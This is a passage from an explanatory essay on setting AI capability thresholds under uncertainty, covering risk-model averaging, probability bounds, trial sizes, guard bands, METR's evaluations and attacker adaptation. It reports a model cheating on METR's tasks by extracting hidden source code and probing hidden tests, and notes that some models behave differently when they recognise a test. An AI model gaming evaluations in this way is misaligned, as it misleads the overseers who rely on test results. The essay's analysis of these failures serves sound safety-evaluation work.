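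Model averaging weights each risk model by how likely it is to be correct. With 90% on the first team's model and 10% on the second's, the old threshold of 105.9 has an 11% exceedance probability, and the threshold must fall to 95.6 to meet an α of 5%. A model with a low weight can therefore change the result substantially. Here, the second team's model accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average risk.

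In a Bayesian analysis, the weights depend on how plausible each risk model seemed at first and on how well it has predicted events since. For rare catastrophes, this track record changes the weights very little. A thousand years without a catastrophe would reduce the second team's weight only from 10% to about 9.1%. Ord and colleagues suggest a better test for risk models that also predict smaller, more common disasters, which is to check those predictions against what happens.

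An average also hides the disagreement behind it. A reader who sees 95.6 cannot tell whether the two teams both arrived at about 95 or are more than 30 points apart. Murray and colleagues calculate a single distribution, which is convenient, but it helps to publish each expert's distribution as well. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes analysts weighting experts by credibility or choosing one. She thinks it can be more effective to bring the experts together to compare their sources and mental models. Two teams whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may find that one counted an attack route the other had never considered, which weighting their estimates would not have revealed.

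### Probability intervals

The 10% weight is itself a guess. Someone unwilling to commit to it could instead allow the second team any weight from 2% to 30%, an approach statisticians call imprecise probability. At the averaged threshold of 95.6, the exceedance probability is then between 2% and 13%.

The threshold depends on which end of the interval must meet α. It is c* = 83.7 if the upper end must, and 103.9 if the lower end is enough. Like the choice of α, this is a value judgement about who should bear the uncertainty, and a developer could easily pick the lenient end without mentioning it.

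If the interval covers every weight from 0% to 100%, the threshold must meet the acceptable risk under each team's model separately, which lowers it to 72.7. This protects people if the second team is right. It also gives a veto to the most pessimistic team admitted to the process, so the rules for admission become very important.

### Bounds that hold for any shape

So far each team's errors have followed a bell curve, and extreme errors may well be more common than that. Cantelli's inequality avoids the assumption. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

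$$P(X \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to α gives $k = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, which is 4.36 when α is 5%. This replaces the multiplier of 1.645 from the bell curve, and the first team's threshold becomes

$$100 + \frac{4.605 - 4.36 \times 2.303}{0.1386} \approx 60.8$$

The best estimate of the risk at 60.8 is about 23,000 times below the limit. The corresponding figure at 105.9 was 44.

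The distribution that makes the bound necessary is not so strange, even though the bound sounds absurd. It gives a 95% chance that the true risk is slightly below the best estimate and a 5% chance that it is 23,000 times higher. This resembles the case that worries Ord and colleagues, in which an argument is either roughly right or badly wrong.

The next table collects the thresholds for the index example, all with α at 5%.

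| What the threshold's author assumes | c* |
|---|---|
| The first team is right, with normal errors | 105.9 |
| The second team has a 10% chance of being right | 95.6 |
| That chance could be anything from 2% to 30% | 83.7 |
| Both teams' risk models must pass | 72.7 |
| The first team's mean and σ are right, but the shape is unknown | 60.8 |
| Both teams must pass, and the shape is unknown | 27.6 |

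If the newest models score 100 and gain 10 points a year, a threshold of 60.8 would restrict even models that are about four years old. A government that tried this would probably not persist for long, and developers would have a strong incentive to claim a smaller σ. The figure is more useful for deciding when a developer must justify its assumptions about the distribution. Between 60.8 and 105.9, the developer would have to give evidence that extreme errors are unlikely, but below 60.8 it would not have to defend any claim about the distribution's shape.

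Some of that evidence may be easy to supply. If the distribution has only one peak, a sharper version of the inequality reduces the multiplier to 2.81 and raises the threshold to 86.6. But a distribution that combines a "roughly right" case with a "badly wrong" case may have two peaks, so a developer can't assume there is only one.

Cantelli's inequality also takes the mean and σ as given, and a wrong risk model can get both wrong. Uncertainty in such inputs can change a bound substantially, even when they are estimated from real measurements. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the most general inequality put the share of material above a given level of radioactivity at no more than 22%. That bound rose to 45% after the analysts allowed, at 95% confidence, for having estimated the inputs from a sample. In *Tail Analysis without Parametric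 Models* (2015), a worst-case bound on the probability of an extreme event ranged from about 6 in a million to 9 in 1,000, depending on whether the analyst used low, middle or high values for three inputs.

A more ambitious approach is to take the worst case over the form of the risk model too. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) sets out a framework in which the analyst specifies every combination of model and probability distribution that fits the available information, then finds the highest probability of failure any of them allows. For AI, the hard part is specifying that set. If it includes every curve that could link capability to harm, some will jump to certain catastrophe just above the capability of the last tested model, and the bound will be 100%.

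### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-term policy. An analyst tests several policies against many possible futures, without first needing agreement on how likely each future is, and looks for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

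In this invented example, costs include both harm and lost benefits, in billions of dollars a year:

| Policy | First team is right | Second team is right | Both are far too optimistic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | 1 | 12 | 100 | 90 |
| Release to vetted users | 4 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Release to vetted users has the smallest maximum regret. In no future is it far worse than the best alternative, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely the third future is.

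But this result depends on an analyst having included the third future in the table and assigned it a cost. If another analyst adds a future in which a vetted user steals the model, and release to vetted users costs 60 while withholding still costs 10, the method selects withholding. The method also doesn't use r* or α, so it can't show on its own that a risk is acceptable. It works best alongside a threshold, for comparing the safeguards and release plans that a developer might use near the limit, because it directs attention to what would make each plan fail.

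### A Bayesian bound on harm

The methods described so far concern one decision about a whole AI model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a safety check that runs while an AI system is working and rejects any action whose probability of harm might be too high.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may be wrong about a danger that only the right member sees. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it will never underestimate the danger. But then a single member with a far-fetched theory can block everything, so the method drops members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

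The procedure starts with a list of theories and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then goes down the list from the most likely theory to the least. A theory stays if it holds at least a fraction λ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. (The paper calls this fraction α, which has another meaning here.) The estimate of harm is the highest that any surviving theory gives. If λ is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then

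$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{surviving theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

at every step and for every action considered, with probability at least 1 − δ. The two numbers of a capability threshold both have counterparts. The level at which the check rejects an action corresponds to r*, and δ corresponds to α.

The guarantee holds even if the situation changes over time and the observations are not independent, but it depends on the strong assumption that the true theory was on the list from the start with a weight above zero. If every listed theory omits the same attack route, the guarantee does not cover that route. For independent data, the paper notes that a system without the true theory will settle on the listed theories closest to it. Those theories may fit everyday observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

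Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game "explodes", killing the agent, if the reward is too high. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires λ below about 1 in 20,000. With λ close to zero, the agent rarely died but could hardly do anything, because the check rejected almost every action. With λ close to 1, it died often. Values in between performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this test, the method did not remove the trade-off between averaging and planning for the worst case, but people could adjust λ to choose a balance between them.

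The paper's open problems include overcaution, the difficulty of computing the weights, and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimator. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the same general idea. It plans a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Such a system would still need a way to deal with theories nobody has thought of.

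### Does α still mean anything?

Some analysts think numbers become pointless when uncertainty is this deep. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013), which is about chemicals that may cause cancer, argues that the range of possible values is often so wide that a numerical assessment is "completely meaningless". *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021) describes a scale from Walker and colleagues on which uncertainty is deep once several systems interact and many futures are plausible, as seems to be the case for AI risk.

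The usual reply is that numbers reveal disagreements that words such as "significantly" hide. A presentation at the 2018 *CRAG Symposium*, held by the Swiss-based risk governance body IRGC, warns that verbal discussion can easily mask important differences between experts. In the index example, both teams could have agreed that the risk at index 100 was "low", although their numbers differ by a factor of 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 did not have large statistical trials either.

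The reply refutes the claim that every α is meaningless, but the objection holds for very small ones. If there is a 1% chance that the risk model is badly wrong in the dangerous direction, no calculation from that model can justify an α of 0.1%. A developer who claims an α that small is reporting only the precision of the arithmetic. For AI today, it is hard to see how a single risk model could justify an α much below a few percent.

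The objection also counts against publishing a single c*. When reasonable weights give thresholds from 83.7 to 103.9, an honest author would publish that range and say who chose the threshold within it. If the range is too wide to settle whether a particular model may be released, readers should know that the decision depends on values and on what further evidence would cost.

### Do worst-case rules forbid everything?

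The opposite complaint is that rules like these would stop all progress. *Ethics and Risk Part 1* (2019) argues that all innovation involves some uncertainty, so absolute precaution "leads to stasis". Anyone can imagine a story in which a new technology kills everyone, and a rule that blocked a technology because of any such story would permit nothing.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that worries about tiny probabilities do not apply to an AI disaster, because the probabilities people claim for one are very far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates of AI risk in general, but it is less clear for one model and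 one named harm, where the first team's figure was 1 in a million.

The complaint that a worst-case rule permits nothing is fair if the rule covers everything imaginable. A rule that covers a limited set of possibilities does permit some things, and how much it permits depends on who may add to the set and what evidence they need. It would be reasonable to require that each addition describe a mechanism consistent with what has already happened. An attack route that security researchers have demonstrated would qualify, but a bare assertion that something might go wrong would not.

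People also tend to apply worst-case rules only to releasing a model. Withholding it has its own worst case, such as an attack that defenders could have stopped with the model's help. Someone who applies the rule to both choices may find that either could end in catastrophe, and the rule then gives no answer unless they also consider which catastrophe is more likely.

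## Testing whether a model is below the threshold

A developer has to judge whether a model is below c* from a test score, which can be wrong. Chance is the easiest source of error to handle, since statisticians can calculate how many trials a claim needs. It is harder to know how to score a model that cheats, how much more capability a determined user could draw out of the model being tested, or how much developers will have improved that model by the next test.

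### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. It sends the model n such requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a record this clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

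$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a developer runs n trials and finds no harmful answers, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 in 100. To get below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956 clean trials. If one harmful answer turns up, it needs about 47,400 trials in all. If it changes the safeguards to prevent that answer, it has a new system and must start counting again. If the graders overlook one harmful answer in five, the developer needs a quarter more trials, even when they find no harmful answers.

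The 95% describes the test procedure, which a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail 95% of the time. It differs from 1 − α, which is a degree of belief about one particular model. Someone with good reason to think the safeguards were weak should be less than 95% sure, even after a clean record, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The formula gives 59 trials when p is 1 in 20. A model that refused all 59 randomly chosen queries would therefore meet xAI's criterion of answering fewer than 1 in 20, with 95% confidence.

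Nuclear engineers use the same number when they simulate an accident without knowing the exact inputs. They can draw the inputs at random, run the simulation 59 times and take the worst result. They can then be 95% confident that this result is at least as bad as 95% of the simulation's possible results, because the chance that all 59 runs fall in the milder 95% is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

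A developer could apply this rule by recruiting 59 people at random from the kind who might misuse a model, giving each a harmless stand-in task, and recording the best result. But the rule does not limit how well the top 5% could do. If 1,000 people try to misuse the model, that group is about the 50 most skilful. Covering 99% of people instead of 95% takes 299 recruits.

All these figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one task tend to turn out alike. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, six runs of one task give about as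 much information as 1.4 independent runs. A developer who wants more certainty should therefore usually add tasks before adding runs.

### Rates too low for any test

Some limits are much stricter than 1 in 10,000, such as aviation's 1 in a billion per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets a limit this strict. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system and watches it run without failure can give only about even odds that it will run for the same time again without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would have to watch a billion hours without failure, which Murray and colleagues convert to more than 114,000 aircraft years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as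 a careful development process, and judged that it could not make up so large a shortfall.

AI developers can avoid part of this difficulty by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Unfortunately, users can do that too. For someone with no strong opinion beforehand, the chance that the next m requests will be clean after n clean trials is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 29,956 clean trials, the chance of getting through another million requests of the same kind without a harmful answer is only about 3%.

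Long tasks are also slow to test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, partly because people have to review suspicious ones. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take at least 30 weeks, and by then the developer would probably have a newer model.

A developer facing a very strict limit needs a different kind of argument, such as one showing that the model cannot do an easier task on which the dangerous one depends. If the model fails 100 varied versions of the easier task, that is fairly strong evidence, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a rare event to get it. The argument depends on the claim that attackers can't get around the easier task.

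### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A query that gets a harmless answer in testing might still get a harmful one once in a million tries, and a developer who records only whether each answer was harmful can miss this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in that answer, without sending the query repeatedly.

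The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest values in the test.

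For example, suppose Q(100) is 1 in $10^6$ and Q(1,000) is 1 in $10^4$. The tenfold increase in queries has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate bring the exponent to 2.67 and then 1.78. The developer should therefore expect one of 100,000 queries to work about once in 60 tries. If the developer had sent 1,000 test queries once each, it would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

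When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, where they forecast only the most effective query, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The average error in these tests was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

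That accuracy is impressive compared with the 3/n rule, which cannot give a useful bound for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 with no failures. But the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers keep the same strategy. Real attackers adapt, so forecasts for deliberate misuse will probably be too low more often than these results suggest.

### Guard bands

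When a test gives a score instead of a count of harmful answers, engineers have another tool, called a guard band. Suppose a shaft must be no more than 10 millimetres wide and the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.1 millimetres. A careful inspector accepts only shafts that measure 9.9 millimetres or less. The guard band is the 0.1-millimetre gap between the two limits.

A guard band can protect either the party being tested or the public. Police who deduct a few kilometres per hour from a speed camera's reading before they fine anyone are protecting drivers from faulty cameras. For a dangerous capability, the guard band should protect the public, so the acceptance limit, the highest score that passes, should be below the threshold.

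In the index example, let the test score have a standard error of 3 points. The simplest method is to stack the margins. The threshold of 105.9 already includes a margin for uncertainty about the risk, and the developer subtracts a second one for test error:

$$105.9 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 101.0$$

The other method puts both uncertainties into one calculation. The assessors' uncertainty about the risk, σ, was 2.303 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing by b converts it to 16.61 index points. Combined with the test error, this gives an acceptance limit of

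$$133.22 - 1.645\sqrt{16.61^2 + 3^2} = 105.45$$

or 105.5 after rounding. Test error lowers the limit by only 0.4 points because the uncertainty about the risk is more than five times as large. Stacking is stricter because it leaves room for both errors to be unusually bad at once. At a score of 101.0, the chance that the risk is over its limit is about 2.8%, not the 5% that the threshold's author chose.

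Both calculations assume that the test is right on average and that its errors are normally distributed. The combined one also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, they would add in full and the combined limit would also be 101.0. They could well be related, because a team that is bad at drawing out a model's abilities will score it too low and may also underestimate what attackers will do with it.

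The choice between 101.0 and 105.5 depends on what the developer has promised. If it promised at most a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the limit, 105.5 is correct. But if a law forbids releasing any model above 105.9, a regulator who wants 95% confidence that a model complies needs the stacked limit of 101.0, because a model that scores 105.5 has about a 44% chance of a true capability above 105.9.

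*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has points of equal size. An error of 3 points therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in capability. For a threshold, the error matters to the extent that it changes the estimated risk. In the example, an error of 3 points multiplies that risk by about 1.5. A developer should estimate this factor for scores near the threshold and not assume that it holds for the whole scale.

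### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A trial may find no effect simply because it was too small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous kinds of laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

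Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes in total are too few to conclude that AI did not help. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

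The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI were also more likely to reach the step. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data.

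Suppose a threshold allows a model to at most double a beginner's chance of success at a typical task, with α at 5%. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2, so these models would fail even though nobody has shown that they help. They would pass if the limit were 2.5.

A significance test assumes that the model has no effect until the data show otherwise. A threshold at a stated risk level has to require the developer to show that the effect is small. This also gives the developer a reason to run a larger, more careful trial, because a small, careless one is very likely to find "no significant difference" but very unlikely to show that the effect is below a limit.

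A convincing trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people complete the core tasks with or without AI, then by the usual approximation a developer would need about 730 people for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that AI does not double the completion rate. That is nearly five times as many as took part.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

More data does not help if the testers cannot agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem in June while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

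METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
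|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard rule, sampling error makes the upper end of the interval eight times the lower end. Changing the rule can multiply the estimate by more than 20. With a threshold of 50 hours, the model would pass under the standard rule, with its whole interval below the threshold, but both other estimates would be above it.

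Whether to count a run as a failure when the model cheats depends on the harm being tested for. A model that cheats on a research task has not shown that it can do the research, so for automated research it makes sense to count the run as a failure. For a cybersecurity threshold, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is close to the ability the test is meant to measure, so counting it as a failure would be much too lenient. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results.

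METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement with no stated probability of error. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

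METR's broader update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they replace an automatic score with people's opinions, so a developer would need to measure how often the graders disagree and include that in the test error.

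### Tests that have become too easy

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if it includes tasks near or above the threshold and the model fails enough of them. If a model solves nearly every task, we can tell only that its ability is above the level of the hardest ones. METR warns that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold c* were 100 hours, that suite could show that a weak model was well below it, but could not show that a strong model was below it.

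An easy test can still save work. If a model fails most of the tasks on a test that any dangerous model would pass, the developer does not need to run a harder test. Developers run into problems when they keep using the easy test after models have begun to pass it.

Replacing a suite can change the results as well. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change would have moved GPT-5 from below a three-hour threshold to above it.

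METR reports the task length, or horizon, at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A developer might want the 99% horizon, for example to know which tasks a model can do without supervision. METR explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. For misuse, lower success rates often matter more. An attacker who can easily try again may be satisfied with a model that succeeds one time in ten, and the model could reach that rate on tasks far longer than its 50% horizon.

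### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a determined user could draw out. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to it, so there is no single setting in which to measure them. Testers try to close this gap. Before its main runs, for example, METR tries a model on a small separate set of tasks, picks suitable agent software and fixes errors unrelated to the model's ability. After the main runs, it checks whether the model ran out of its computing allowance.

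The biology trial shows how large the gap might be for ordinary people. Hong and colleagues gave everybody four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model judge what was going wrong. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences for a task that involved assembling DNA. People who used AI more did not do better, so using it for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

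These are realistic results for untrained beginners in 2025, and a threshold for that group could use them, but not one that also covers skilled or persistent attackers. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also predates the models of 2026, some of which can probably make up for a user's lack of skill.

A guard band for random error does not cover the elicitation gap, because the gap is almost always in the same direction. Suppose that users of earlier models eventually got 8 index points more out of them than the developer's tests had, on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The acceptance limit in the index example becomes

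$$133.22 - 8 - 1.645\sqrt{16.61^2 + 3^2 + 4^2} \approx 96.7$$

Of the 8.8 points that this takes off the limit, the average gap accounts for 8 and its variation for less than one. A developer gains far more by getting better at drawing out a model's abilities than by repeating the same weak test. (Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and then the gap in earlier models is a poor guide.)

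Tests can also overstate what a model can do outside them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. It finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark, and that the difference is growing. This is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who can choose the targets and tasks that best suit the model. A developer could reasonably correct for the overstatement in the risk model, when estimating how much an AI with a given score would help an attacker, but should not assume that it cancels the elicitation gap without evidence about both.

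### Growth between tests

A test result also goes out of date. Developers keep training a model after testing an early version, and users build better tools around it after its release. In the index example, new models gain 10 points a year. If a developer tests every six months and wants one result to cover everything it builds until the next test, it must lower the acceptance limit by another 5 points, from 105.5 to 100.5.

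The pace of improvement can change. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. One sceptic said the published version was "missing too much". The estimate also covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.

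Even a rough estimate of the speedup affects how large the margin should be. If the index rose at 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, models would gain 6.5 to 15 points in six months, so a 5-point allowance would be too small. The developer could subtract 15 points, but that would restrict many safe models. It would usually do better to keep the 5-point allowance and test more often, every three months if the pace has doubled or every two if it has tripled.

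Some evaluations already cover future models. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR checked whether this conclusion still applied. It found no important change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Such a conclusion saves time, but only if the tester says in advance what would invalidate it, such as a jump in the score or a new training method, to which the trend from older models may not apply.

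## When attackers, developers and AI systems respond

The calculations so far treat risk as a fixed quantity that people measure well or badly. That is reasonable for a pump, which fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer has estimated it. With AI, an accurate estimate can become wrong because people act on it. A criminal group can read a published threshold and plan around it, and a developer can adjust its model or its tests to stay under it. Some AI models also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

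### The dispute over terrorism risk

American risk analysts argued about this problem years ago when assessing bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given pathogen, acquire it and so on. A computer model then multiplied these probabilities along each sequence of events, much as engineers multiply the failure rates of a reactor's parts.

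The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes in this work, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to the fixed probabilities. Its draft argued that the probability that an adversary picks some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explained that terrorists choose the weapon and target that best serve their aims, given the obstacles they see. The old probabilities therefore no longer apply when the obstacles change.

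They also argued that multiplying many small probabilities would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant. This argument is less convincing because, although any one detailed plan is unlikely, an analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the plans still captures the total risk.

In its official reply, DHS (2008) said that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which the US government could not always predict itself, even with ten years of work on computer models. DHS argued that the relevant measure is the damage terrorists *expect*, and that there are hardly any data on this. It added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities.

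Gerald Brown, one of these five members, took the argument further with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown and Cox imagine terrorists who read the official ranking of five possible attacks. If the terrorists avoid the top two because they expect the defender to be ready, and the bottom two because those seem too hard, they carry out the third, and the ranking is wrong because they read it. If they are instead unsure what will work and copy the top entry, the ranking comes true, but a randomly generated ranking would have come true too.

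Defenders of the DHS method answered that analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that nobody can take account of knowledge they do not have. This reply seems decisive, because an expert can allow for an attacker's aims, as DHS said, but a single fixed probability cannot also reflect what the attacker learns later. DHS was right, though, that assuming a perfectly informed attacker would also be an error.

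The same question arises for AI, where risk is usually estimated by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The experts Murray and colleagues consult can allow for extra attempts if they think of them. But if a developer adds a safeguard that pushes attackers towards another route, the inputs for that route don't change until someone revises them.

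### Attackers choose the weakest path

Suppose a group has three ways to attack a company, with success chances of 10%, 20% and 30%. An assessor who assumes the group is equally likely to use each one puts the average chance of success at 20%. If the group knows the figures, it will choose the best route and succeed 30% of the time. If the company then blocks that route completely, the assessor's average falls to 10%, but the group switches to the next best route and still succeeds 20% of the time.

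Attackers who know more than the assessor also benefit from the assessor's mistakes. Suppose ten routes have the same estimated chance of success, and each estimate has an independent error of about a factor of three (a standard deviation of 1.151 on the logarithmic scale). The best of the ten will typically be more than five times as likely to succeed as estimated, so an attacker who can find it faces much weaker defences than the assessor believes. The assessor also needs a list of the routes, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

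Brown and Cox show how research by attackers can change which defence is best. In their example, a group can attack port A, with a 30% chance of success, or port B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can either guard one port heavily, which cuts the toll there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the toll at each to 200,000.

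In a conventional analysis, the group is expected to attack B, so guarding B is the better choice. It saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for splitting the defences. But suppose the group can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the group attacks A. Splitting the defences now saves 576,000 lives on average, while guarding B still saves 540,000.

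The research also raises the overall chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although neither port has become easier to attack. An AI model could have the same effect just by helping people tell good plans from bad ones. In Brown and Cox's example, a group that can research both ports makes fewer attacks but still succeeds 72% of the time. This doesn't support their suggestion that better-informed attackers can be *less* of a threat because they give up on hopeless attempts.

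Past attacks can be misleading too. Brown and Cox invent these records:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will guard against A. But guarding against A pushes attackers towards B, where each group does about twice as well. B looks safe only because mostly ordinary attackers have tried it. A developer with the same records might set a lenient threshold for help with B, which would be a mistake if skilled attackers were about to switch.

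### More attempts as success becomes likelier

Attackers may also try more often when an attack is likelier to work. In the index example, let the doubling of risk every 5 points come entirely from each attempt's chance of success. If the number of attempts rises in proportion, it doubles every 5 points too, so the risk quadruples. The slope b goes from 0.1386 to 0.2773, and the threshold becomes

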